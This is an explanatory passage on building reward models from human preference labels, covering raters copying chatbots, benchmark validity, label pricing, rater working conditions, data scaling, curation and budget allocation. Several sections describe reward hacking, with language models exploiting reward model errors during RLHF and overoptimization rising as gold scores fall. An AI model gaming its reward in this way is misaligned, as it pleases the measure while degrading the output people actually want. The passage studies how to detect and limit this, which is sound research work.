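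Dsouza and Kovatchev's results show that high agreement between labels doesn't mean people produced them. They also derived labels from several small language models, based on the probability each model assigned to each response. Pairs of models agreed with a kappa of 0.75 or more, compared with about 0.4 for the students. The items the models disagreed on were almost entirely different from those the students disagreed on. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and raters today have access to much better ones.

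It is hard to measure how common the practice is in a given project. Raters have good reason to hide it, and AI-text detectors can't be used on clicks. They can be used on written reasons, but a rater may choose honestly and have a chatbot tidy up the explanation, or copy the chatbot's verdict and write the explanation by hand. Blocking copy and paste doesn't stop raters from photographing the screen. Ordinary gold items don't catch the practice either, because a good chatbot gets them right.

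A better way to catch raters who copy from chatbots is to include items that careful people get right and popular chatbots get wrong. On 20 such items, a rater who is right 85% of the time would give the chatbot's answer about three times, while a rater copying the chatbot would give it nearly every time. These items are becoming rarer as models improve, and each new model requires a new set.

Most items have no known answer to check raters against, a problem that *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses. One method is to run the chatbots that raters are likely to use on the same pairs, then look only at the pairs where the chatbots pick A. Honest raters should still tend to agree on which of these pairs should be B, because they are reading the same responses. A rater who copies the chatbot adds no information beyond its choice, so their answers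 won't help predict other raters' answers. This method needs many overlapping ratings, and it will miss a rater who consults a chatbot only on hard items.

A ban on AI help is hard to enforce, and some help makes raters more accurate. Jain and colleagues found this when they showed raters evidence without a verdict. I would give raters an approved tool, log what it shows them and ask them to declare anything else they use. The collector can then at least compare ratings made with and without help.

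### Testing the reward model

The cheapest test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, which the collector sets aside before training. These should include all the pairs from some prompts and some raters, so that the test covers prompts and raters the reward model has never seen. The result means little until the collector compares it with the ceiling set by rater agreement. An accuracy of 72% is poor if raters agree 90% of the time, but it may be the best achievable if they agree 72% of the time.

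Average accuracy can also hide poor results on some tasks or groups of raters. If the reward model is right on 78% of the pairs from 90% of the raters and on 55% of the pairs from the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 76%. The collector should break the results down by task and by group of raters, and compare each group with its own ceiling. A low figure may mean that the reward model has not learned the group's preferences, or that the group's members disagree with each other.

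Public benchmarks test skills that the collector's own pairs may not cover. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas: facts, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased messages from real users. In most areas, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. A reward model that gets 90% of separate comparisons right would get all three right only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

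The ties in RewardBench 2 are questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. RewardBench 2 reports results by task but not by group of raters. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit individual preferences.

A more realistic test is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the collector measures the quality of the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt, on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among finished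 responses.

### Whether test scores predict the trained model

Benchmark scores predict reinforcement learning results much less well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models when used for training.

Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model with a leading model's recipe rather than download the leading model.

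*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. One improved the language model it trained and the other made it much worse, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs. The reward model that did harm had more often picked the right response for a bad reason. For example, if a user says that a presentation went terribly and the reward model prefers the kinder reply because it has bullet points, reinforcement learning will teach the language model to use bullet points.

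Across all the reward models Lai and colleagues tested, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the model trained with it. The correlation rose above 0.92 when they counted a reward model's choice as correct only if its reason was also sound. This is promising, but it is based on about seven reward models, some of which the team had trained to do well on the stricter measure. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

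A larger experiment supports this. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement mainly with another reward model, not with people, although a GPT model acting as judge gave similar results.

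Their explanation is that accuracy counts all errors equally, although some affect training more than others. An error about a response that the language model almost never writes has little effect. Ranking two bad responses in the wrong order usually doesn't matter either, because training discourages both. Some errors even help. Suppose a language model often writes a mediocre answer and very rarely an excellent one. If the mediocre answer gets a fairly good score, training makes it more and more common and may take a very long time to find the excellent one. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this problem. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure so that mistakes among low-scoring responses counted less. The adjusted measure was usually a better predictor, but still a weak one.

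The size of the gaps between a reward model's scores also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model writes, even if the ranking is perfect. The same reward model may give more widely spaced scores to another language model's responses and train that model well.

Best-of-N results don't have this problem to the same degree, because selection changes the language model's behaviour far less than training does. The drift penalty provides a way to compare them. For the best of N responses, the average logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is

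ln N − (N − 1) / N

Choosing the response that the reward model scores highest out of 16 shifts the output from the original model by a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. Ziegler and colleagues let their models drift by 6 nats on one writing task and 10 on another. Reaching 10 by selection would take the best of about 60,000 responses, so a reward model can pass a best-of-16 test and still have faults that will show up in training.

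All of these experiments used fairly small language models, and none shows that accuracy is irrelevant. It is sensible to reject poor reward models based on held-out accuracy and a benchmark, then do short training runs with two or three of the rest. People should compare the trained models' responses with the original model's at several points in each run. If the reward keeps rising while people's preference for the new responses falls, the language model is exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

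Some of those people should come from outside the rater pool. Ziegler and colleagues warn that when the same raters supply the training data and judge the result, a good score shows only that the model has learned to please them. Somebody also needs to monitor training while it runs. In one of their runs, a coding error reversed both the reward and the drift penalty. The instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to halt training, just as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

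## What labels cost and how much more data improves a reward model

A rater's hourly pay is only part of the price of a label. The developer also pays the company that supplies the rater, buys extra ratings to check the others, and throws some of the work away. For a label that reaches the training set:

price per usable label = (hourly pay × minutes / 60) × (1 + vendor markup) × (1 + extra ratings for checks) / share of labels kept

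Published figures mostly cover pay, so a buyer has to estimate the rest.

### What raters earn

The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article from September 2026 that cites Mercor's summary of three job sites. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Mercor says its own experts average $111, and it advertises $60 to $150 for lawyers and $110 to $250 for physicians. In October, PYMNTS found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. A rare skill can affect pay as much as a licence. A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January mentions pay of up to $150 an hour for poets, but up to $45 for a video editor.

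The cost of the same work can vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates that platforms advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. For medicine and nursing, the median advertised rate was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. Part of the gap may come from differences in the mix of doctors and nurses, or in the countries where each platform hires. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised over four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

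Raters can also earn less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that promised Swedish-speaking raters at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

Vendors rarely publish their markup, but Mercor's can be roughly estimated from news reports. Bianet, a Turkish news site, puts Mercor's gross revenue at about $2 billion a year as of June 2026. The Star reported in August that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year. On these figures, customers would be paying about 37% more than the contractors receive. If the $4 million covers only working days, the markup is closer to 100%.

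### What a vendor contract looks like

Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The early batches are for calibration, and the buyer should expect to throw out more of them than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

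This schedule is hard on a team that can't train on a batch and test the result within days, because the team can't tell the vendor what to fix before the next batch arrives. The contract continues anyway, and raters may spend the last weeks comparing responses from a model the team no longer trusts. Postponing is also hard, because vendors book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

Lambert also warns of commercial problems. Vendors tend to put large or famous customers first and may discount the first batches to win business. Some have delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data or models trained on it, so a team that plans to publish should negotiate release rights before signing. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model.

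He gives no discard rates, but discarding labels raises the price of the usable ones. For example, if a buyer discards half of the labels from the first two weeks, a fifth from the next two and 5% from the last two, it keeps 75% of the total, so each usable label costs a third more than each delivered one.

### The price of a usable label

The table applies the formula to a generalist comparing two short answers and a physician comparing two pieces of medical advice. The generalist earns $31 an hour, the average for trainers, and the physician earns $180, the midpoint of Mercor's advertised range.

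| | Generalist | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $31 | $180 |
| Minutes per comparison | 4 | 15 |
| Pay per comparison | $2.07 | $45.00 |
| After a 40% vendor markup | $2.89 | $63.00 |
| After extra ratings for checks (15% and 20%) | $3.33 | $75.60 |
| After discarding a quarter of the labels | $4.44 | $100.80 |

The times and checking rates are assumptions, but four minutes per comparison is consistent with Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, which used thousands of rater hours to produce about 65,000 comparisons. At four minutes each, those would take about 4,300 hours.

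Less than half of the final price goes to raters for labels that the developer uses. Reducing the share of discarded labels from 25% to 10% would save as much as cutting the generalist's pay from $31 to about $26, and is a much better way to save money. The physician's label costs about 23 times as much as the generalist's because the hourly pay is about six times as high and each comparison takes nearly four times as long. A tool that finds the relevant medical guideline for the physician could therefore save more than negotiating hard over pay.

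At these prices, $500,000 buys about 113,000 usable labels from generalists or 5,000 from physicians. With a 100% markup, the prices rise to $6.34 and $144. These figures exclude the cost of the developer's own staff, who write the instructions and review the batches.

### How working conditions can affect labels

A vendor can lower the price by giving raters less time for each task. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, whom it called Victoria, who worked on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and raters who ran over weren't paid for the work. The project's workforce also tripled. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she found only three hours of work. She spent much of the rest of the time refreshing her screen, unpaid, in case a task appeared. The grading criteria kept changing,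 and team leaders rarely answered questions about them.

Another rater, Deniz, worked for the Russian company Yandex on a team of 30. After two years, the whole team learned by email that the project was over.

These are only two accounts, but other evidence suggests that irregular work is common. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At its average rate of $111 an hour, that is 72 minutes of paid work a day. According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, intrusive screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material.

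Neither account measured the effect on labels, but there are good reasons to expect one. A rater who loses pay by running over time has more reason to skip the fact-check and choose the answer that looks better, or to copy a chatbot's verdict. Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to prevent such copying, and Mint reports that the company has caught some contractors doing it. When a project ends without notice, the developer loses people who have learned its standards, and their replacements have to learn them from scratch.

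Faster rating can also cost more. Suppose halving the time per comparison lowers a rater's accuracy from 84% to 75%. If errors are independent, the majority of three hurried raters is right 84% of the time, the same as one careful rater. But three ratings at half the time each cost 50% more than one careful rating. The same superficial features probably mislead all hurried raters, so even three may not match one careful rater.

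A buyer can use the contract to require pay for the extra time that difficult items take, a minimum time per task, and notice before the instructions change. It should also record the date of every change to task times, instructions or team size, and have raters relabel a set of earlier items after each change. Otherwise, it may mistake a drop in label quality for a change in the model's responses.

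### Why each improvement costs more

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points and required no new labels.

Each doubling of the data needs twice as many new labels as the previous one, so the cost per point of improvement also doubles. The table uses the generalist's rate of $4.44 per label.

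| Comparisons | New labels | Cost | Cost per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 8,000 | $36,000 | $32,000 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 16,000 | $71,000 | $65,000 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 32,000 | $142,000 | $129,000 |

At the physician rate of $100.80 per label, even the first of these doublings would cost about $730,000 per point. These figures illustrate how costs grow and aren't a forecast for a current project, because the 1.1 points come from one narrow task and old models. The gains must also shrink as the reward model approaches the limit set by rater agreement. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

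Besides improving accuracy, more labels make a reward model's mistakes harder for a language model to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this exploitation at OpenAI, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons the gold model had labelled. They then either selected the responses a small reward model scored highest or trained a language model to raise that score, and scored the results with the gold model. Typically, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising.

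In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that number, more data led to higher gold scores and less exploitation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't help at all. The experiments used GPT-3-era models, so 2,000 is not a minimum for today's models. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models need about as many comparisons as smaller ones to start improving, but they mention that other internal results contradicted this.

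A newer experiment gives a clearer picture of the returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the researchers recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any number of responses. This peak closely followed a simple formula, where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants:

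peak gain = a + b × √(ln M)

If a were zero, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the gain by 12%, and going on to a million would raise it by another 10%. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A formula using ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but a straight line explained only 57%. Steep diminishing returns are therefore well established in this setting, although the labels did not come from people.

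Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so their results don't show the effect of collecting more comparisons for the same prompts.

They also prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is how far the language model drifts from its starting point, in nats, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001, then 30,000 comparisons support about 4.1 nats of drift, and 120,000 support about 5.5. Training further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Nobody can measure p directly, so a team can't use the formula to decide exactly when to stop, but it suggests that a team with few labels should stop earlier.

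### What more data can and can't teach

The returns also depend on what the reward model has to learn. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. Users had already voted, so the researchers didn't have to pay for labels.

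More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written ones that were off topic or contained a planted error. On questions with objectively correct answers, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no clear improvement at any model size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains part of this. As training went on, length and formatting had less effect on the models' scores, while some of the subjective tests favored longer or richer answers. Stack Exchange voters and the people behind those tests may also have different tastes. The result shows that millions of votes from one community are a poor substitute for asking the people whose tastes matter, but it doesn't rule out learning subjective preferences from more data.

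The source of the votes affected scores even on general tests. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on the original RewardBench, one trained on Reddit scored 77.0, and one trained on Quora scored 69.0. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, so votes on a narrow subject can teach a model to judge responses on other subjects too.

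Training on free votes first can also make paid labels more useful. The researchers took models already trained on forum votes and trained them further on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The earlier training helped most when the human dataset was small, with gains of over 10% on some tests. A team with a few thousand expert labels should probably try this before buying more.

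### Curation compared with volume

The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, which also includes the comparison of single datasets, reports the most detailed public test of whether to buy more preference pairs or better ones. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing pairs and spent about nine months working out which labels to trust.

In the first stage, people checked a sample of pairs to create gold labels. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, with up to eight similar human-judged examples supplied for each pair. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For every pair the reward model got wrong, the team fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for the language models to label. If it was right but not certain, they fetched fewer, with four when it gave the correct answer a probability of 60% and one at 90%. They repeated this eight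 times, so most of the labelling went to pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was less certain about.

In the second stage, which needed no people, the team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. They then used it, with the best reward model from the first stage and the language-model judges, to filter the remaining millions of pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models would keep and 92% of those the models would reverse.

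In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the total, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Models chose or confirmed most of the labels in the curated data under human guidance, so the cost of that data includes the gold labels and the filtering behind it.

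The first stage also shows how much the human guidance contributed. These are average benchmark scores after its eight rounds:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered by models without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Human guidance raised the score about five points more than filtering by models alone did, and reversing bad labels added another four. Reversing them without human guidance barely helped, giving a score of 74.5.

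The team also tested what raters need in order to do this well. The same raters checked three similar sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checks raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also saw a description of the task and of what a good answer should contain, the gain was 1.1 points. With the full procedure, which added search engines, language models and detailed rules for using them, the gain was 3.2 points.

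Before the raters' corrections, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain could be chance. The gain from the full procedure is too large to be chance. Raters had to make the final decision themselves, but some had already seen a model's assessment of whether each response was correct, so their labels may contain some of the models' mistakes.

Good tools can justify a much higher price per label. If the full procedure made each label three times as expensive, a fixed budget would buy a third as many labels, but a set of that size would have produced eight times the gain of unaided checking. Liu and colleagues didn't report how much longer the full procedure took, so the true cost ratio is unknown.

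Raters could discard a pair if they couldn't tell which response was better, and the team gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs. This makes sense for training a reward model to recognise good answers, but it removes many of the cases that would show where people disagree.

### Correcting Skywork's budget example

Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. A five-minute label at $0.70 is $8.40 an hour, well below the average trainer's pay. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without payment. The team of fewer than 20 raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 over nine months, costing $10,000 to $70,000. A commercial vendor would probably charge more.

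Their budget formula adds up three kinds of work:

budget = gold labels × price + silver labels × price + last-stage pairs × price

Their example has a budget of $50,000, with prices of $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver label and $0.01 for a pair in the last stage. Buying 100,000 gold labels would use the whole budget, so they propose buying 50,000 for $25,000. They allocate the other $25,000 to 500,000 silver labels and "several million" pairs in the last stage, but the silver labels alone would use all of it. Three million pairs would cost another $30,000.

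| | Published plan, with 3 million last-stage pairs | Corrected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels at $0.50 | 50,000 for $25,000 | 50,000 for $25,000 |
| Silver labels at $0.05 | 500,000 for $25,000 | 200,000 for $10,000 |
| Last-stage pairs at $0.01 | 3,000,000 for $30,000 | 1,500,000 for $15,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $50,000 |

The corrected plan still produces 1.75 million pairs, more than the example's one million. But it depends heavily on the price of human labels. At $4.44 each, $25,000 buys only about 5,600 gold labels, and 50,000 would cost $222,000. The team suggests that about 100,000 carefully chosen gold labels are enough for strong results, but the minimum is unclear.

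Liu and colleagues recommend that developers stop collecting data when another million curated pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a threshold, such as 0.3 points. At $0.01 per pair, a million pairs cost $10,000, so this threshold means paying up to about $33,000 per point. It is sensible to check with a short training run before paying for the next million.

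## Dividing a fixed annotation budget

A collector with a fixed budget can buy ratings of more pairs or more ratings of each pair, and can use human raters or an AI judge. Few budgets cover human ratings of every pair, so the collector also has to decide which pairs people should rate.

### More pairs or more raters per pair

Suppose each pair has a right answer and a rater finds it 84% of the time, the accuracy that InstructGPT's agreement rate implies. Of 100 labels, 84 point the right way and 16 the wrong way, so the signal is only 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 times as strong as it would be with perfect labels. Weakening a signal reduces the information in each label by the square of that factor. For n pairs whose final labels are right with probability p, an approximate measure is:

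information = n × (2p − 1)²

If each rater is right 84% of the time, 100 pairs labelled once each provide about as much information as 46 perfectly labelled pairs. With three raters per pair, the majority is right about 93% of the time, and 100 pairs provide about as much information as 74 perfectly labelled ones. That is 1.6 times the information for three times as many labels, so labelling three different pairs once each is usually better than labelling one pair three times.

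The exception is when pairs are expensive to prepare. If preparing a pair costs as much as c labels, three raters per pair give more information for the money when:

0.74 / (c + 3) > 0.46 / (c + 1)

This is true when c is above about 2.3. The table shows what a budget equal to the price of 12,000 labels would buy.

| Cost of preparing a pair, in labels | One rater per pair | Three raters per pair |
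|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 pairs, information 5,550 | 4,000 pairs, information 2,980 |
| 1 | 6,000 pairs, information 2,770 | 3,000 pairs, information 2,230 |
| 2.3 | 3,640 pairs, information 1,680 | 2,260 pairs, information 1,690 |
| 10 | 1,090 pairs, information 500 | 920 pairs, information 690 |

The break-even cost is 1.2 labels if raters are right 75% of the time and about 9 labels if they are right 95% of the time. For ordinary chat, a model can write two responses for a few cents, so one rater per pair is better. Three raters per pair may be better for a coding task that an engineer spent an hour setting up.

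The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. When they share misconceptions, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did, extra raters improve the label less. It also assumes that the reward model trains on the majority label, which treats a 2–1 vote like a 3–0 vote. Training on all three votes keeps that difference and lowers the break-even cost somewhat.

Theoretical results are similar for tasks with right answers. According to *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016), the lowest achievable error falls exponentially with the product of the number of raters, their reliability, and a measure of how easy the item is. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves that the labels needed per item grow with the logarithm of 1/error. Reaching a 1% error rate therefore takes roughly twice as many labels per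 item as reaching 10%, and no other way of assigning raters can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor.

Some direct evidence also supports spreading labels over more items. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used three datasets in which three raters had labelled the emotion in each line of a conversation. The researchers hid one rater's label and predicted it from the others. Revealing a second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as revealing the first.

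They then compared two ways to spend the same number of labels, with budgets averaging from 0.5 to 2.5 labels per line. One spread the labels evenly, and the other gave some lines all three labels and the rest none. Spreading the labels evenly predicted the raters' votes on the next line better in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. But the all-or-none method was an extreme alternative, and forecasting emotion labels is quite different from training a reward model. The study supports the calculation above but can't confirm its break-even point.

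The collector needs some repeat ratings, whatever they cost, to calculate an agreement rate and work out how accurate a reward model could be. Finding out whether people disagree about a particular pair takes about ten ratings.

Test sets also need several labels per pair, because people will examine the reward model's individual errors. If the model is right on 90% of pairs and each rater is right 84% of the time, the model's choice will differ from a single rater's label on about 23% of pairs, and most of those apparent errors will be the rater's mistakes. If each label is instead the majority vote of five raters, the model's choice will differ from it on about 13% of pairs, and most of those will be real model errors.

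### Human or AI feedback

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of human and AI feedback at equal cost. It prices a human preference pair at $1.30 and an AI pair at about $0.01 for general helpfulness or $0.02 for summaries. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI pairs on helpfulness.

For the AI pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the conversations and both responses. A larger model then judged each pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and the majority of its judgments decided the preference. Judging accounted for nearly 99% of the cost of the helpfulness data. The human pairs came from existing public datasets.

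The researchers trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. They spent $100 to $1,000 on each kind of data, and also tried $13,000 of human data (10,000 pairs). An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from the test set.

AI data did at least as well as every human dataset at every budget up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. On helpfulness, the best human dataset overtook the best AI result for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summaries, the best human dataset never matched the best AI result. For example, the Llama model beat the reference summary 72% of the time with AI data and 59% with $13,000 of human data.

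Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. The Qwen model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

Mixing human and AI data generally gave worse results than using the better kind alone. For the Llama model on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%. But Banerjee and colleagues tried only mixtures in which 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, enough for at least 9,500 human pairs at $1.30 each. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a few well-chosen human labels would improve a large AI dataset.

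There are several reasons not to conclude that AI judgments are better than human ones:

- An AI judge scored the results, and it may favour the style that AI-written data teaches. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the sample is small.
- The prompts and responses differed as well as the labels. The human summary data dates from 2020, so a model that imitated its preferred summaries was learning from much older models.
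- The trained models were small, and larger ones might respond differently to the same data.
- The $1.30 price came from a 2022 project and covered only raters' pay. However, a higher price would strengthen the case for AI data. At $4.44 per usable label, 10,000 human pairs would cost $44,400.

The human datasets also varied greatly in quality. The worst, which inferred preferences from Reddit scores, left all three models below their untrained starting point. In the best, raters with explicit guidelines compared an assistant's responses.

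Skywork-Reward-V2 used human labels differently from Banerjee and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In Skywork-Reward-V2, human guidance raised reward models' scores by about five points more than filtering by AI alone. The human labels served as examples for AI judges and showed where the reward model was going wrong, so one label could improve many AI labels. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, each human label supplied one training pair, so people were competing with AI on volume.

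The projects also measured different things. Skywork-Reward-V2's benchmarks included many questions with right answers, where a careful person with a search engine can correct an AI judge. Banerjee and colleagues measured which answers an AI judge preferred.

Both results support using AI to label in bulk and people to find and correct its mistakes. The levelling-off in Banerjee and colleagues' results fits this too, because more labels from the same judge can't remove that judge's consistent errors. The argument doesn't apply when the aim is to learn what the public thinks, since an AI label isn't the opinion of a member of the public.

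### Which pairs to send to people

One approach is to have AI label everything and people check the labels most likely to be wrong. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, had one model label each item and another estimate the chance that the label was wrong. People then reviewed as many items as the budget allowed, with suspicious items more likely to be chosen:

chance of review = review budget × estimated error / sum of all estimated errors

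Suppose people can review 100 of 1,000 items, and the items' estimated chances of being wrong add up to 200. An item with a 40% chance of being wrong then has a 100 × 0.4 / 200 = 20% chance of being reviewed. When training a model on the labels, the researchers adjusted its loss to account for these unequal chances of review.

On most of their datasets, models trained this way came within 2% of those trained entirely on human labels, while cutting the cost of human labelling by up to 90%. Checking usually worked best when one model labelled the items and a different one checked them. The tasks, such as identifying the object in a picture, had known answers. The savings may not carry over to matters of taste, where a checking model can flag an unusual preference as an error.

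**Uncertainty-based selection** instead looks for the pairs from which the reward model would learn most. It usually works like this:

1. People label a random batch of pairs.
2. The team trains a reward model on the batch, or several versions of it.
3. The reward model predicts the outcome for every unlabelled pair.
4. People label the pairs with the most uncertain predictions.
5. The team retrains the reward model and repeats the process.

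The choice of uncertainty measure affects which pairs get labeled. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list predictive entropy, which is highest when the predicted chance of either response winning is 50%, and the variance of the predicted gap between their scores. Suppose five versions of a reward model all give response A a 50% chance of winning. Their predictions match, so another label will probably improve them little. For a different pair, they give A chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average is again 50%, so the entropy is the same for both pairs, but only the second pair has a high variance, and a label there would show which versions are wrong.

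**D-optimal design** also considers what the labels already collected have covered. It represents a pair by z, a list of the differences between its two responses on each feature the reward model uses. If p is the predicted chance that A wins, the pair's information is:

information = p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

With many features, the single-feature formula d² × p(1 − p) becomes a matrix, a table with an entry for every combination of two features. D-optimal design adds up the matrices of all the labelled pairs and picks the new pair that most increases the total's determinant. The determinant is a single number that is larger when the labels give more precise estimates for all the features together.

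For example, suppose a reward model uses only accuracy and warmth. The labels so far provide 9 units of information about how much raters value accuracy and 1 unit about how much they value warmth, with no overlap, so the determinant is 9 × 1 = 9. A new pair that adds a unit on accuracy would raise it to 10 × 1 = 10, while one that adds a unit on warmth would raise it to 9 × 2 = 18, so the method picks the warmth pair. This shrinks the range of plausible values for the two features together by 29%, compared with 5% for the accuracy pair.

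The method can also choose the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a reliability β for each subject, which multiplies the gap between the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. The information becomes:

information = β² × p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

The most reliable rater isn't always the most informative. If the gap between two responses is 3 points, a rater with reliability β = 2 picks the better one 99.8% of the time, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. A rater with β = 1 picks it 95% of the time and provides about 4.6 times as much information. But if the gap is only 0.5 points, the more reliable rater provides 3.3 times as much information as the other. A collector with both kinds of rater should therefore give the close comparisons to the more reliable ones.

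The researchers also suggest that legal questions shouldn't go only to lawyers. That conclusion doesn't hold in practice, because their model assumes that less reliable raters make random errors around the right answer. Non-lawyers may all fail to notice that a case is outdated, and asking more non-lawyers won't reveal the mistake.

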